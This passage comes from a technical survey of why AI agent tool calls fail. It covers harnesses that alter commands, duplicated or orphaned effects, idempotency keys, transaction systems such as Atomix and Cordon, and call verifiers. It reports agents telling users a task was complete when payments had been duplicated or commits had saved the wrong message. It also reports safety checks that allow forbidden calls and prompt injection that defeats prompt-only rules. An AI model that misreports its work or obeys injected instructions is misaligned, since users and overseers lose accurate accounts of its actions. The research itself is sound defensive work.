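| Claude Code, Git Bash | 7,491 | 902 | 12.0% |
| Claude Code, PowerShell 5.1 | 2,407 | 125 | 5.2% |
| Codex, PowerShell 5.1 | 2,084 | 172 | 8.3% |
| Total | 11,982 | 1,199 | 10.0% |

The 12.0% is therefore a share of the risky calls. Of all 47,828 calls, 2.5% were changed. Even so, 23 of the 27 sessions with at least 100 Bash calls contained at least one changed call.

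Most of the Bash changes were merged backslashes. Of the 663 calls with merged backslashes that ran without repair, 535 (80.7%) executed the wrong action and returned no error, though some of these may have done no harm to the task. By contrast, all 11 truncated commands that ran without repair failed with an error, probably because half a command is rarely a valid command.

The true rate in these sessions was higher than 12.0%. Claude Code wraps the agent's command in text, and the replay used the shortest wrapper that it generates. In the real sessions, a longer wrapper could push a command over the length limit. But this company's rate may be unusual. Two outside developers contributed Windows sessions, and only 7 of their 657 exposed calls changed, about 1%. How often the problem occurs evidently depends heavily on what the agent is asked to write.

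Agents now commonly run commands through PowerShell. According to Anthropic's documentation, Claude Code uses it when Bash is absent, and according to OpenAI's, the Codex app uses it by default on Windows.

### Linux and other harnesses

On Linux, a harness that passes the command to Bash as an argument seems to be safe. None of 4,012 calls by nine developers changed, nor did any of 161,214 Codex calls from the outside developers. Trouble starts when the harness processes the command before Bash parses it, or uses a different shell. Yang and colleagues ran five collections of commands through each kind of handling and counted the changes:

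| Handling on Linux | Changed silently | Changed with an error |
|---|---|---|
| Passed to Bash as an argument | 0 | 0 |
| Typed into an interactive Bash (Terminus-2) | 4 | 3 |
| Split and rejoined with semicolons (SWE-ReX) | 12 | 1 |
| Special characters escaped (OpenHands) | 29 | 5 |
| Run by dash, a simpler shell, instead of Bash | 45 | 27 |

Terminus-2 enters commands as keystrokes, so a tab triggers automatic completion and an exclamation mark can recall an old command. This affected published scores, though not many. The researchers found changed keystrokes in 137 of 4,356 scored runs on the leaderboard of Terminal-Bench 2, a test of command-line work. Anthropic's changelog for Claude Code also lists a fix for a bug that mangled exclamation marks in piped commands.

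All ten harnesses in the study changed at least one call, but they faced different tests, so the results can't be used to rank them. The worst result came from Qwen Code, where launching through `cmd.exe` turned 30 of 31 multi-line commands into empty programs. Gemini CLI and DeepSeek Harness each altered 2 of 20 deliberately awkward test values on Windows, and the agent received a success message every time.

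Tools that an agent reaches through the Model Context Protocol can have the same fault, since many start a shell or program of their own. Ten of 22 servers changed at least one test value. A server for fetching web pages changed a backslash in an address to a forward slash. When asked to write to `a:b` on Windows, a file server put the text in a hidden stream attached to the file `a`. Both servers reported success, and neither tool's description mentions the behaviour.

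### What happens to the calls that follow

A changed call can damage every later call that uses its result, even if those later calls arrive intact. To measure this, Yang and colleagues built IEC-Bench from the kinds of change they had observed. It includes 135 chains of three to seven dependent calls, 67 pairs of tasks that differ in a single piece of text, 10 multi-line programs and 46 tasks from Terminal-Bench 2. Only one task in each pair contains text that triggers a change, so a model that fails that task but passes the other probably failed because of the software between agent and tool. They tested qwen3-coder-plus, Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, Qwen2.5-72B and Hermes-3, which builds on Llama 3.1 70B.

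When the harness appended commands to the PowerShell launch, as Aider does, each model had a call changed in at least 128 of the 135 chains. The researchers had chosen nearly all the chains because they contained a value that needs quotes, so this result doesn't estimate everyday risk. In 483 of the 524 affected runs, the first tool call was already changed, and in 492 the tool rejected the first changed call. The runs therefore provide little evidence about how a silently altered value spreads through later steps.

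In a smaller test, thirteen models had to make a Git commit (a saved version of a project) with quotation marks in its message. All of them wrote a correct command, but only 1 of 39 runs saved the intended message, and in 19 the agent reported success. Any tool that later read the project's history would get the wrong text.

When a change causes an error, the agent tries to correct a command that was never wrong. In another test, a file name containing `&` reached PowerShell without its quotes, and the error message identified the ampersand as the problem. The first command failed in all 45 runs, and agents then rewrote their commands, taking two to seven steps in total. In the company's sessions, agents recovered from 162 of 306 parse errors caused by the path by retrying, gave up on 30 after retries and never retried the other 114. Each eventual success used 3.9 times as many tokens as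 one request without errors.

The path can also change how models rank, although less than Yang and colleagues suggest. Qwen2.5-72B solved 29 more chains than Hermes-3 when arguments were passed directly as JSON, but 2 and 3 fewer on the two PowerShell launches. Repairing the path restored leads of only 5 and 4 chains. Most of the lead that Yang and colleagues conclude the path removed must therefore have disappeared because Qwen2.5-72B was worse at writing shell commands than at filling in JSON fields.

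### Why the model gets the blame

The record of a failed run contains the agent's call and the tool's reply, but not the text that reached the program. A person or language model reading the record sees a syntax error directly after a command and will naturally suspect whoever wrote the command.

*Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (2025), a study of failures in groups of agents, introduced three ways to have a model assign blame. The model reads the whole log at once, goes through it step by step, or repeatedly halves it to locate the error. Yang and colleagues tried all three on 102 failures from the company's sessions. Human annotators, who had agreed on each label, attributed 56 of the failures to the path.

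| Method | Path failures recognised (of 56) | Others wrongly blamed on the path (of 46) | Cohen's kappa |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole log at once | 0 | 0 | 0.00 |
| Step by step | 29 | 20 | 0.04 |
| Repeated halving | 25 | 20 | 0.01 |
| Witness and parser | 54 | 1 | 0.77 |

The judge that read the whole log attributed 97 of the 102 failures to the model. The comparison puts the judges at a disadvantage because they ran on Qwen2.5-72B, an older model, and were designed to identify the agent at fault, not a faulty launch. Even a newer model that knew how PowerShell behaves would have to guess the cause, though it might guess better.

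The 56 cases also do not show that the path causes more than half of all failures in practice, because the sample covered only loud failures and the researchers drew it separately from each verdict their own method had given. Their count of all 426 Bash and Python parse errors in the sessions is a better guide. They traced 306 to the path, 84 to the agent and 36 to a further interpreter that the command had started. The wrapper had cut short the command in 253 of the 306, so a single length limit in one launch accounts for most of the 426 errors.

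Bug reports show a similar uncertainty about whether the model or the harness is to blame. *Understanding Agent-Reactive Bugs at the Model-Harness Boundary* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) examines 255 bugs that appear only when a harness mishandles a particular model response. In 108 of them, the agent gave no sign of trouble. Users often asked for safeguards in the harness, while developers sometimes blamed the model. *Engineering Pitfalls in AI Coding Tools* (Zhang, Uddin and colleagues, 2026) places 25% of 3,864 bugs in Claude Code, Codex and Gemini CLI at the command execution stage, which comes after the model has finished writing. That category covers much more than altered commands.

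### Repairing the path

Adding more quotes or backslashes everywhere doesn't work well, because the next parser may treat them differently. When Yang and colleagues planted faults at known hops, requoting every argument fixed only 3 of 30. Their repair program, INTACT, uses the measured hop to choose a form that the hop can't alter:

- If Git Bash cuts or alters a long argument, INTACT saves the command in a file and has Bash read the file.
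- If PowerShell 5.1 drops quotes on the way to a program, INTACT adds the backslashes that the program expects, so Node receives `console.log(\"test\")` and reads it correctly.
- If the wrapper also removes quotes, INTACT first adds the backslashes and then encodes the whole script, so that the wrapper has nothing to parse.
- If no form will survive, INTACT refuses the call and tells the agent what it did not run and why. This happens to every multi-line command under `cmd.exe`.

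One test of INTACT replayed the recorded actions of failed IEC-Bench tasks over a repaired path, so the model could not choose new actions. INTACT rescued 137 of the 173 failures that involved a changed call (79.2%). It rescued none of the 187 failures without a changed call, which is good evidence that the repair fixes only the path. Of the 36 changed-call failures that remained, 22 occurred at an action that no hop had changed, and in 12 the agent had already given up after a misleading error.

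As expected, the order of hops mattered. On the appended PowerShell launch, repairing only the process interface rescued no tasks, repairing only the wrapper rescued 31, and repairing both rescued 69.

In another test, three of the models ran live with either INTACT or one of several alternatives. The table gives the total number of tasks they passed.

| Launch and tasks | No repair | INTACT | Command in a file | Agent told about the path | Fuller error report | Reflexion, 10 tries | INTACT, 10 tries |
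|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PowerShell, one argument: pairs (201) | 104 | 129 | 103 | 85 | 101 | 148 | 172 |
| PowerShell, one argument: chains (405) | 35 | 74 | 39 | 35 | 45 | 81 | 155 |
| PowerShell, appended: pairs (201) | 26 | 127 | 103 | 25 | 23 | 50 | 181 |
| PowerShell, appended: chains (405) | 9 | 74 | 39 | 5 | 8 | 36 | 150 |
| Claude Code's Git Bash: pairs (201) | 109 | 125 | 125 | 112 | 104 | 131 | 162 |
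| Typed into Bash on Linux: pairs (90) | 74 | 86 | – | 79 | 79 | 86 | 88 |

Reflexion has the agent reflect on a failed attempt and try again. In this test, the agent also learned from the scoring program whether it had failed, which a real agent usually couldn't. Saving the command in a file matches INTACT on Git Bash because the two make the same repair there, but on PowerShell it leaves the process interface unchanged. Even with a sound path between agent and tool, the models solved only 74 of 405 chains on the first try, so most of their remaining failures had other causes.

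Yang and colleagues' conclusion that an agent cannot repair the path from inside is doubtful for stronger models. In *QuoteBench*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave models 56 Bash tasks and ran each answer with and without one extra parser. The parser cut the success rate of GPT-5.6-sol's answers from 94.6% to 30.4%. With one sentence in the prompt disclosing the parser, the model wrote different commands and passed 91.1% of the tasks. Six of eight model configurations gained at least 30 percentage points from the disclosure, while Qwen3.5-27B gained nothing. Yang and colleagues tested three models, all older than any of these.

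However, relying on the model requires a prompt that describes the path correctly. The commands that GPT-5.6-sol wrote for the extra parser passed only 55.4% of tasks when Li and colleagues ran them without it. A repair in the harness avoids this requirement, and in their tests correct escaping completely undid the parser's damage.

Outside the benchmark, INTACT rerouted 3,577 Bash commands in the last three weeks of the company's recordings, including 227 that would otherwise have changed. It added a median of 4 milliseconds to each command. The version for Codex and three other harnesses added 396 milliseconds. Upgrading PowerShell would solve part of the problem without INTACT, but newer versions keep the old rules for batch files, which common tools such as npm use to start on Windows.

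Rewriting commands also creates a security risk. Many harnesses decide whether an agent may run a command by checking its text, and the text of a command that reads a file doesn't show what the file contains. Yang and colleagues therefore have Claude Code apply its permission rules to the original command before INTACT's version runs.

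## Why can every call succeed and the task still fail?

A task can fail even if the harness delivers every call intact and every tool does exactly what the call specifies. *When Tool Calls Succeed but Workflows Fail* (Trofimov and Novikov, 2026) gives the example of an agent that books a trip on a budget of 1,500 euros. To save time, it books a 900-euro flight and a 700-euro hotel in parallel. Both bookings succeed, but together they cost 1,600 euros. The agent abandons the trip and cancels the hotel, but the flight is non-refundable, so the customer loses 900 euros.

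The broken condition concerns the two prices together, and the agent checked it only after buying something it couldn't return.

### What happened and what the harness knows

A booking is an external effect, a change that a tool makes in the world. Trofimov and Novikov describe a task by its effect history, which separates events in the world from what the harness has observed of them.

An agent attempts an operation, such as paying an invoice, and the attempt may or may not have an effect in the world. A retry is a second attempt at the same operation. The agent may later try to cancel an effect with a compensating action, such as a refund. An effect survives if it occurred and nothing cancelled it. For each attempt, the harness has one of three observations: confirmed, failed or unknown. The task ends by either committing, which asserts that all its required operations took effect, or aborting.

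An outcome is recorded as "unknown" when the harness has no confirmation of whether the effect occurred. For example, `issue_refund` may have refunded the customer, but if its reply gets lost, the harness records the outcome as unknown. Databases in a shared transaction can resolve such cases with a recovery protocol. Outside tools usually don't run one, so the outcome stays unknown unless the tool offers a way to check it.

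On this account, an execution is safe if the effects that remain are consistent with how the task ended. The trip fails this test because the task aborted but the flight booking remained.

### Eight anomalies

Trofimov and Novikov list eight ways effects can go wrong and derive what a tool would have to provide to rule out each one.

| Group | Anomaly | Example | What the tool must offer |
|---|---|---|---|
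| Uncertainty | Duplicated effect | The agent pays an invoice twice | A way to recognise repeated attempts at one operation |
| Uncertainty | Missing effect | The agent closes an order that nobody has paid for | An authoritative outcome, and a joint commit if several effects must occur together |
| Uncertainty | Orphaned compensation | The agent refunds a payment that may never have happened | A way to settle the outcome before compensating |
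| Workflow | Uncompensated residue | The flight survives the cancelled trip | A way to prevent the effect or safely undo it |
| Workflow | Premature effect | A job offer goes out before approval, which the company then denies | A quote, a dry run or a temporary hold |
| Workflow | Contaminated speculation | Invitations name a room that the agent has since given up | Stable identifiers, so that the harness can track what depends on what |
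| Interaction | Conflicting effects | Two agents publish incompatible versions of one file | A statement of which operations can run in either order, or a mediator that orders them |
| Interaction | Phantom compensation | A supplier acts on an offer that the agent then withdraws | Control over who can see the effect, and when |

All three uncertainty anomalies begin with an attempt to pay whose outcome is unknown. They differ in what the agent does next.

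| | Duplicated payment | Missing payment | Orphaned compensation |
|---|---|---|---|
| In the world | The payment goes through | The payment fails | The payment fails |
| The harness observes | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown |
| The agent's next action | It pays again | It marks the order as complete | It issues a refund |
| Result | The supplier has two payments | The order is complete but unpaid | The agent has refunded money that it never paid |

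Contaminated speculation can occur when an agent explores several plans at once and keeps the best one:

1. The first plan makes a temporary reservation for a meeting room.
2. The second plan sees the reservation and sends invitations that name the room.
3. The agent chooses the second plan and commits it.
4. It aborts the first plan and cancels the reservation.

The guests now have invitations to a room that nobody has booked. Database engineers call the equivalent error a dirty read, in which one transaction uses data that another later withdraws.

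Some anomalies count as violations even if everything turns out well, such as refunding a payment without knowing whether it went through. A refund tool avoids this problem if it checks that the original payment went through. A premature effect is sometimes unavoidable. For example, an agent that negotiates for a user can't learn the other side's answer without sending an offer. Trofimov and Novikov therefore let a system specify which anomalies it guarantees to exclude.

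They conjecture that their three groups cover every loss of control that the model can represent. The groups leave out both planning errors, such as booking a hotel in the wrong city, and tools with false declarations.

### Why an unknown outcome leaves no safe choice

When the agent doesn't know whether a payment went through, it can retry and risk paying twice, commit and risk leaving the invoice unpaid, or refund and risk returning money it never paid. If it aborts without a refund, the payment may still stand. It can also wait, but then the task stays unfinished.

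Checking the account before retrying a payment doesn't always work. *Where Does Exactly-Once Live?* (Li, 2026) proves this by comparing two cases in which a payment request times out. In one, the request never runs. In the other, it is still in transit and takes effect after a delay δ. Let λ be the time a completed payment takes to show up in the account. Until δ + λ has passed, the agent sees a timeout and an account with no payment in both cases.

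Suppose the agent always completes the task within time T in the first world, which it can do only by paying again. If δ > T + λ, it observes the same things in the second world up to time T, so it pays again there too, and then the original payment arrives. Without help from the tool, an agent that is certain to finish will therefore sometimes pay twice. A published limit Δ on the time in transit would help, because the agent could wait for Δ + λ and then check. None of the tools in Li's study document such a limit.

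Li measured how often this happens with LIMBO, a set of six simulated services that record every effect. Most of their write operations offered no protection against repeats. These are the results for six leading models of September 2026, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5:

| Fault | Runs with a duplicate |
|---|---|
| The action took effect, but the reply was lost | 0.5% |
| The action took effect, but the server returned an error | 8% |
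| The request was still in transit | 56% |
| The network delivered the request twice | 74% |

Current models clearly tend to check before retrying, which is enough when a check can resolve the fault. Each task also ended with an instruction to do everything exactly once, which helped. When Li removed that sentence for six models, duplicates on these faults rose from 12% to 22%, mostly because of the weaker models.

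A misleading check can be worse than no check. Agents duplicated 28% of unprotected writes when they could check them immediately, 31% when the records appeared late, and 13% when they couldn't check at all. When they couldn't check, they usually asked a human operator, who knew the answer. Agents reported the task as completed in 90% of the runs that contained a duplicate, so the user would rarely learn of it from them.

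Trofimov and Novikov describe three further limits on tools that reveal nothing of their inner state:

- If two agents make irreversible changes whose order matters, no general repair exists afterwards. Something must put the changes in order beforehand.
- If an outsider has already reacted to an effect, undoing the effect doesn't undo the reaction. The harness can only control when outsiders see it.
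- If a task needs irreversible effects from several tools, software above those tools can't guarantee all or none. The second could fail after the first has gone through.

The last limit would affect the trip even with a larger budget. If the hotel were also non-refundable, it could sell out just after the agent bought the flight. To prevent this, both companies would have to support a prepare step. Each would promise that it can complete its sale, and neither sale would go through until both had promised.

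Trofimov and Novikov leave formal proofs of the four limits to future work, although Li's result supports the first.

### What MCP tools declare

The Model Context Protocol defines four standard true-or-false hints about a tool's behaviour, and a server may omit any of them.

| Hint | Question | Value assumed if omitted |
|---|---|---|
| `readOnlyHint` | Does the tool leave its environment unchanged? | False |
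| `destructiveHint` | If it changes something, could the change be destructive? | True |
| `idempotentHint` | Is it safe to repeat the call with the same arguments? | False |
| `openWorldHint` | Does it deal with outside entities? | True |

A March blog post from Model Context Protocol (2026) stresses that a server's claims about its tools are hints and not contracts. A server can claim that a tool is read-only even if the tool deletes the user's files, so clients must not rely on hints from servers they don't trust.

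Trofimov and Novikov counted how servers use the hints. On 27 July 2026 they copied the official MCP registry and asked all 9,234 servers with a remote address for their tool lists. Of these, 4,838 returned at least one tool, for a total of 98,291 tools. The researchers did not call any of the tools, so the census covers only what servers declare about them. It also excludes servers that run only on the user's own computer.

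One publisher, Pipeworx, supplies 44,227 of the tools (45.0%) and sets all four hints on every one, so the hints look much more common than they are among other publishers.

| Share of tools | All tools | Without Pipeworx |
|---|---|---|
| At least one hint | 74.0% | 52.8% |
| All four hints | 61.7% | 30.3% |
| No hints | 26.0% | 47.2% |
| Explicitly marked as destructive | 3.1% | 3.2% |

Even all four hints together omit most of the information a harness needs. `idempotentHint` comes closest to a required capability, since it covers part of what would prevent duplicates. For `issue_refund`, the correct value is false. The harness can then avoid repeating the call blindly, but the hint doesn't specify how to check whether the first attempt issued the refund. No hint describes how to look up an outcome, undo an effect, place a temporary hold or coordinate two agents. Trofimov and Novikov conclude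 that the hints can't fully express any of the eight capabilities.

Tools can offer more by other means, such as including a key in their input schemas, but a client must then learn how each particular tool works. MCP also introduced experimental "tasks" in November 2025, which return an identifier that the client can use to check whether a long operation has finished. This helps with unknown outcomes, but the reply containing the identifier can also get lost.

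### Idempotency keys

An operation is idempotent if repeating it has no further effect. A payment is not naturally idempotent, but a service can make it so with an idempotency key, a string that identifies one intended operation. The caller sends the same key with every attempt. The service acts on the first request with that key and returns the original result for any repeats.

Paying again with the original key solves the problem of the request in transit, because the service will act on whichever request arrives first and ignore the other. Li proves that an agent can safely repeat a call with the same key until it gets a reply, provided that the service acts on each key at most once and resumes any interrupted batch where it stopped.

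In Li's tests across four models, adding optional keys to every write that needed them reduced the share of runs with duplicates from 28% to 4%. The agents used keys in 98% of the runs with a fault, with no change to their instructions. None of the 432 retries that reused the original key after a late request produced a duplicate. The remaining late-request duplicates came from agents that had sent the first attempt without a key or had changed the key on the retry, such as by adding `-retry1`.

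Models can also choose the wrong key when they see more than one. Liu, Liu and Lu (2026), in *RetryBench*, showed three versions of GPT-5.6 a timed-out call, its valid key and, in most conditions, a second key that was no use for the retry. GPT-5.6 Sol and Terra always reused the valid key, but GPT-5.6 Luna was sensitive to how the prompt described the other one:

| Description of the invalid key | Luna reused the valid key (of 40) | Luna used the invalid key | Luna did not retry |
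|---|---|---|---|
| No invalid key shown | 40 | 0 | 0 |
| "Alternative key string" | 39 | 0 | 1 |
| "Unrelated key string (not a recommendation)" | 22 | 0 | 18 |
| "Candidate recovery key" | 10 | 11 | 19 |

This is a harsh test, because the last label steers the model toward the wrong key and all three models ran with reasoning off. Even so, a harness could avoid the problem by storing the key for each operation and attaching it automatically, which Li also recommends.

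A service may remember an idempotency key only for a certain time, and *Evidence-Guided Recovery for AI Agents with Ambiguous Tool Outcomes and Partial Execution* (2026) notes that an expired key does not justify a retry. If the service repeats the result of the first call, that result may no longer match the current state.

The service must also distinguish a retry from a new request. *Agent-First Tool API* (2026) describes a design in which every tool that changes something requires a key, computed from some of the call's arguments. By default, a second call with the same key within 24 hours returns the stored result. This protects against accidental repeats, but it could also block intended ones. If a customer returned two identical kettles on the same day, the second refund would need an argument that distinguished it from the first, such as an item number.

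### Checking before a retry

If a tool accepts no keys, the harness can at least check whether an action took effect before repeating it. Mansoor, Phadke and Rana (2026), in *Verified Tool Calls Improve LLM Agent Reliability Under Non-Atomic Failures*, built a wrapper that combines this check with keys:

1. The wrapper sends the call with a key computed from the agent, the type of action, its content and an approximate time.
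2. If the tool clearly reports success or failure, the wrapper passes this on.
3. If the outcome is unclear, the wrapper waits briefly and then checks the action's postcondition.
4. If the condition holds, the wrapper reports success. If it doesn't, the wrapper sends the call again with the same key. If the check is inconclusive, the wrapper tries again later, up to a limit.

The check has to cover the whole result. An invoice's row may exist but lack an amount, so checking only that the row exists isn't enough.

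The tests ran the wrapper with Gemini Flash-Lite on two simulated tasks, activating a customer and recording an invoice, with 25 runs for each combination of task, fault level and method. At the highest fault level, 35% of calls timed out after the request had been sent, and other faults were also common.

| Task at the highest fault level | Duplicates without wrapper | Duplicates with wrapper | Success without wrapper | Success with wrapper |
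|---|---|---|---|---|
| Activate a customer | 72% | 20% | 64% | 100% |
| Record an invoice | 76% | 20% | 96% | 100% |

The wrapper was compared with a weak baseline, since the other agent's prompt told it to retry without checking and to leave out keys. The success rates may also be too high. The first task requires exactly one welcome message, but the stated formula for success checks only the customer's status and activation date, so a run that sent two messages could still count as a success.

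In a separate test on the first task, a version that checked but never retried did slightly better than the full wrapper. It succeeded in about 80% of runs and produced duplicates in 20%, while the full wrapper succeeded in 72% and produced duplicates in 28%. The difference is small for a test of this size, but it suggests that most of the benefit came from avoiding unnecessary retries.

Li tried the same kind of check with newer models and found almost no benefit. Claude Opus 5.5 completed 77% of faulty runs without a duplicate whether or not the check was used, and GPT-6 Sol went from 79% without the check to 78% with it. These models already check for themselves, and neither they nor the wrapper can detect a request that is still in transit. The weakest of the four models, MAI-Code-1.1-Flash, improved only from 59% to 62%.

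A more elaborate guard, which also notified the model that it would verify retries, made GPT-6 Sol worse at handling late requests. Its duplicate rate rose from 50% to 71% because it relied on the guard's check and checked with the human operator less often. Automatic retries in a layer below the model did more damage. They reduced the share of faulty runs completed without a duplicate from 72% to 50%, because they repeated each action before the model received any sign of a fault.

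Waiting before the check works if the delay is short and has a known upper limit. With a delay of 90 seconds, waiting 120 seconds gave 99% success. When delays ranged from 40 seconds to 2 hours, waiting an hour gave only 84%, and the average run took 50 simulated minutes. Optional keys gave 92% in under a minute.

### Compensation and transactions

Keys and checks protect a single operation, but the trip went wrong because of how two operations combined. Database engineers would normally put both in a transaction, so that either both take effect or neither does. Ordinary web services don't let an outsider group operations this way. A common substitute is the saga, a method from 1987 that pairs each step with a compensating action, such as cancelling a booking. If a later step fails, the software runs the compensating actions for the completed steps. This works for a refundable hotel booking,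 but not for steps that can't be undone, such as sending an email.

Mohammadi, Potamitis and colleagues (2026), in *Atomix*, combine compensation with delay. A developer writes a short adapter for each tool, which states what the tool affects and whether its effect is reversible. Atomix then treats three classes of effect differently:

| Effect | When the agent calls the tool | If the transaction commits | If it aborts |
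|---|---|---|---|
| Reversible, such as a refundable booking | Atomix runs the call at once | The effect becomes final | Atomix compensates |
| Bufferable, such as a local file change | Atomix stores the change | Atomix applies it | Atomix discards it |
| Irreversible, such as an email | Atomix holds the call and tells the agent that it is queued | Atomix makes the call | Atomix discards the call |

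When the agent has finished a group of actions, the harness seals the transaction, so that nothing more can join it. Atomix must then make sure that no earlier work can still interfere. Let R(T) be the resources that transaction T has read or may change, and let e(T) be the latest logical timestamp among those reads and effects. Each resource r has a frontier, which reaches a timestamp only after all earlier transactions on r have finished. T can commit only when

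frontier(r) ≥ e(T) for every r in R(T).

Atomix also aborts and retries the transaction if any data the transaction read has since changed. In a test with four agents changing the same orders, Atomix allowed no conflicts, compared with about five per run without transactions. Agents working on different orders did not have to wait for one another.

A developer would classify the trip's non-refundable flight as irreversible, and Atomix would hold the purchase. But Atomix has no information about the budget. In a test by Mohammadi and colleagues, it committed all 22 transactions that broke such a rule, but stopped them all when a custom check ran before the commit. A check that added up the two prices would save the 900 euros, as long as the agent could get the prices before buying. The seat might sell out while Atomix held the booking.

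Mohammadi and colleagues compared Atomix with their own implementations of other methods. In one test, GPT-4.1 carried out 30 retail tasks while 30% of tool calls failed in some way. In another, the system had to avoid sending an email that was part of a failed transaction.

| Method | Tasks completed cleanly | Unwanted emails sent (of 500) |
|---|---|---|
| Atomix | 57% | 0 |
| Restore a checkpoint and replay | 53% | 200 |
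| Saga (compensation only) | 7% | 400 |
| Try, then confirm or cancel | 3% | 0 |
| Lock, log and roll back | 3% | 0 |
| No transactions | 0% | 500 |

Atomix and checkpoint replay are effectively tied on the retail tasks, with 17 and 16 successes, and they stayed close in a larger test. They differ more clearly in the email trials, because replay can send the same email again. However, the 500 email trials are weaker evidence than their number suggests, because they cover five causes of failure with 100 trials each, and for each method a given cause produced an unwanted email either every time or never.

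Two other methods also sent no unwanted emails but needed 30 to 50 lines of code per tool, compared with 17 for Atomix. These results depend on correct adapters. When the researchers deliberately misclassified the email tool, Atomix sent 300 of the 500 unwanted emails.

*Cordon* (Chen, Dong and colleagues, 2026) treats a whole task as one transaction. The agent's file changes go into a shadow copy of its workspace that only the agent can see, and messages and other external actions wait in an outbox. Cordon also records which results the agent used to produce each change or message. Before anything takes effect, it checks the complete set against the user's intent, the agent's permissions and the system's policy. It then either applies the changes and releases the messages, or discards everything.

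In one example, an agent reads a log that contains a secret key, summarises the log and prepares a message to colleagues. Each call is reasonable, and the message may not contain the exact key. Cordon can still block the message because its records connect the message to the log.

Cordon was tested on 45 tasks in which an agent running DeepSeek-V4-Pro would break a policy. Without protection, all 45 violations took effect. Methods modelled on existing defences stopped 14 in time, and Cordon stopped all 45. The tasks were built around the risks Cordon looks for, mostly leaked secrets, sensitive changes and mass deletions, so the results show that the design works as intended but not how much it would miss elsewhere.

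Cordon undid a failed step in a median of 4.17 milliseconds, and the agent could continue correctly in all 15 trials. With Git's reset and clean commands, the agent could continue correctly in 12 of 15, because they didn't restore changed file permissions. When a user approved every risky action, the average task took 31.4 seconds, including the wait for approval, instead of 25.6. Cordon did not reduce the agent's success rate on ordinary tasks from two standard benchmarks.

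Neither system can resolve an unknown outcome without help from the tool. If Cordon crashes after sending an action, it resends the action only if an idempotency record shows that the first attempt did not complete. Otherwise, it records the available information and leaves the case for audit or compensation. Atomix can prevent repeats within a single running process, but Mohammadi and colleagues don't claim that it does so across several machines.

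## How do verifiers enforce a contract around each call?

A verifier is a program or model that tests a call or its result against stated conditions, such as the budget that Atomix did not check. Verifiers differ mainly in how much they can examine. A schema validator reads the arguments of a single call, while others also keep a record of earlier results or inspect the machine on which the call will run.

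### What a schema can check

In July 2026 the Model Context Protocol moved its input and output schemas to JSON Schema 2020-12, a more expressive version of the usual schema language. Caldeira (2026), in *Improving tool-call reliability with JSON Schema 2020-12*, explains that a schema can now require a field only under some condition, or require a call to match exactly one of several forms. An output schema can describe a list or a single value as well as an object. Previously, tool authors often left conditional rules in the tool's free-text description, where no program could enforce them.

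Caldeira's example is a bank tool, `transfer_funds`. Transfers above $10,000 need an approval code, and a call must describe either an internal transfer or an international wire, not a mix of the two. He published the tool twice, once with these rules in the description and once with them in the schema, and sent both versions an internal transfer of $12,500 without a code. The schema version rejected the call at once and named the missing field. The description version passed the call to the bank's ledger, which returned only "transfer rejected".

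Neither version moved any money, because the ledger enforces the same rule in both. The schema rejected the call earlier and gave a reason the agent could use. The agent then copied the code from the user's prompt and succeeded on its second attempt. Caldeira had deliberately removed the code from the first call, because a capable model often includes it anyway. The example therefore shows how the mechanism works but not how often it helps.

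The demonstration's approval code is a fixed string printed in the schema, so any caller can copy it. A validator can confirm that the field contains the right text, but not that anybody approved the transfer. For a real bank, Caldeira leaves that decision to the server.

A similar rule would partly prevent the error in the refund example. If the schema required a manager's code for refunds above €500, it would stop the €4,250 payment, but a €2 refund entered as 200 would still go through as €200.

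### Asked, checked or impossible

A schema has no effect unless a program checks data against it, so Weng and colleagues sorted the 5,017 conditions they found around model calls by how firmly the surrounding software enforces them.

| Level | Meaning | In the refund example | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt-only | The program asks the model to comply and never checks | The prompt says to get a quote before paying | 21.9% |
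| Code-checked | The program tests the value and rejects or repairs a bad one | A program looks up the quote number before the call runs | 70.5% |
| Capability-bound | The model has no means of breaking the condition | The harness doesn't offer `issue_refund` until a quote exists | 7.6% |

A condition stated only in the prompt fails whenever the model makes a mistake or obeys an instruction hidden in a web page. Code can't test some of these conditions, such as a request to reason carefully, but it could easily test others. The researchers counted 268 conditions on form that were stated only in the prompt, across 27 of the 40 systems. In one financial agent, the prompt limits the model to eight indicators and requires exact names, but the program checks only that the reply contains a tool call.

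These shares cover only the conditions that developers wrote. To estimate which conditions were needed, Weng and colleagues used four language-model agents. The first described what each call had to achieve, without mentioning how the code did it. The second, which never saw the code, derived the necessary conditions from that description. The third extracted the conditions that the code enforced, and the fourth compared the two lists. Human reviewers checked all or a sample of the output at each stage.

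By this measure, 63% of the necessary conditions were not fully met. Most call sites (82%) had code that checked something both before and after the call, but only 5.3% met every condition. The 5.3% figure sounds worse than it is because it largely follows from the 63%. If programs met 37% of conditions at random, a site with four conditions would meet all of them only about 2% of the time. Programs usually test whether a reply parses, but often fail to test whether its content is acceptable, for example whether the model chose a tool it was offered.

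Some checks can let forbidden calls through. Gemini CLI, a coding agent, has an optional safeguard that asks a model whether a tool call complies with a security policy. The safeguard's code can finish in six ways, and five of them allow the call, including when the request fails or the reply is empty. In Skyvern, which operates a web browser, the policy engine denied a forbidden click in every test, but the code that performs clicks never read the decision.

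Weng and colleagues judged 290 of the 1,697 gaps (17%) to be technically exploitable. They had excluded gaps whose only effect was a failed or poorer run, so the share that matters for reliability is probably higher. For 38 weaknesses that they triggered, changing the code to enforce the missing condition stopped the original attack every time and fully closed 23 of the weaknesses. Labelling untrusted text in the prompt was less dependable. Of three cases, it removed the harmful effect in one and changed nothing in another. In the third, the model had not produced the effect even before the labelling. These results are decent evidence for moving conditions from the prompt into code wherever code can check them.

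### ToolGate step by step

ToolGate, from Liu and colleagues, puts a code check on both sides of each tool call. At its centre is a record called the trusted state, a list of entries that each have a name, a value and a type. At the start it contains only facts from the user's request. The system then works as follows:

1. The model either answers the user or writes that it needs a tool, with a short description of what for.
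2. A search program finds the ten tools that best match the description, and a small model ranks them.
3. ToolGate tests each candidate's precondition against the trusted state and drops the tools that fail.
4. The model fills in the arguments for a remaining tool, and the tool runs.
5. ToolGate tests the result against the tool's postcondition, which can cover its fields, types, ranges and consistency with the state.
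6. If the result passes, ToolGate adds it to the state. If not, it discards the result, leaves the state as it was, marks the tool as failed and tries the next candidate.

The third step can be written as a formula. Let r(t) be the ranking score of tool t, and let ok(t) be 1 if its precondition holds and 0 if it doesn't. The probability of choosing t is then

p(t) = r(t) · ok(t) / Σ r(u) · ok(u),

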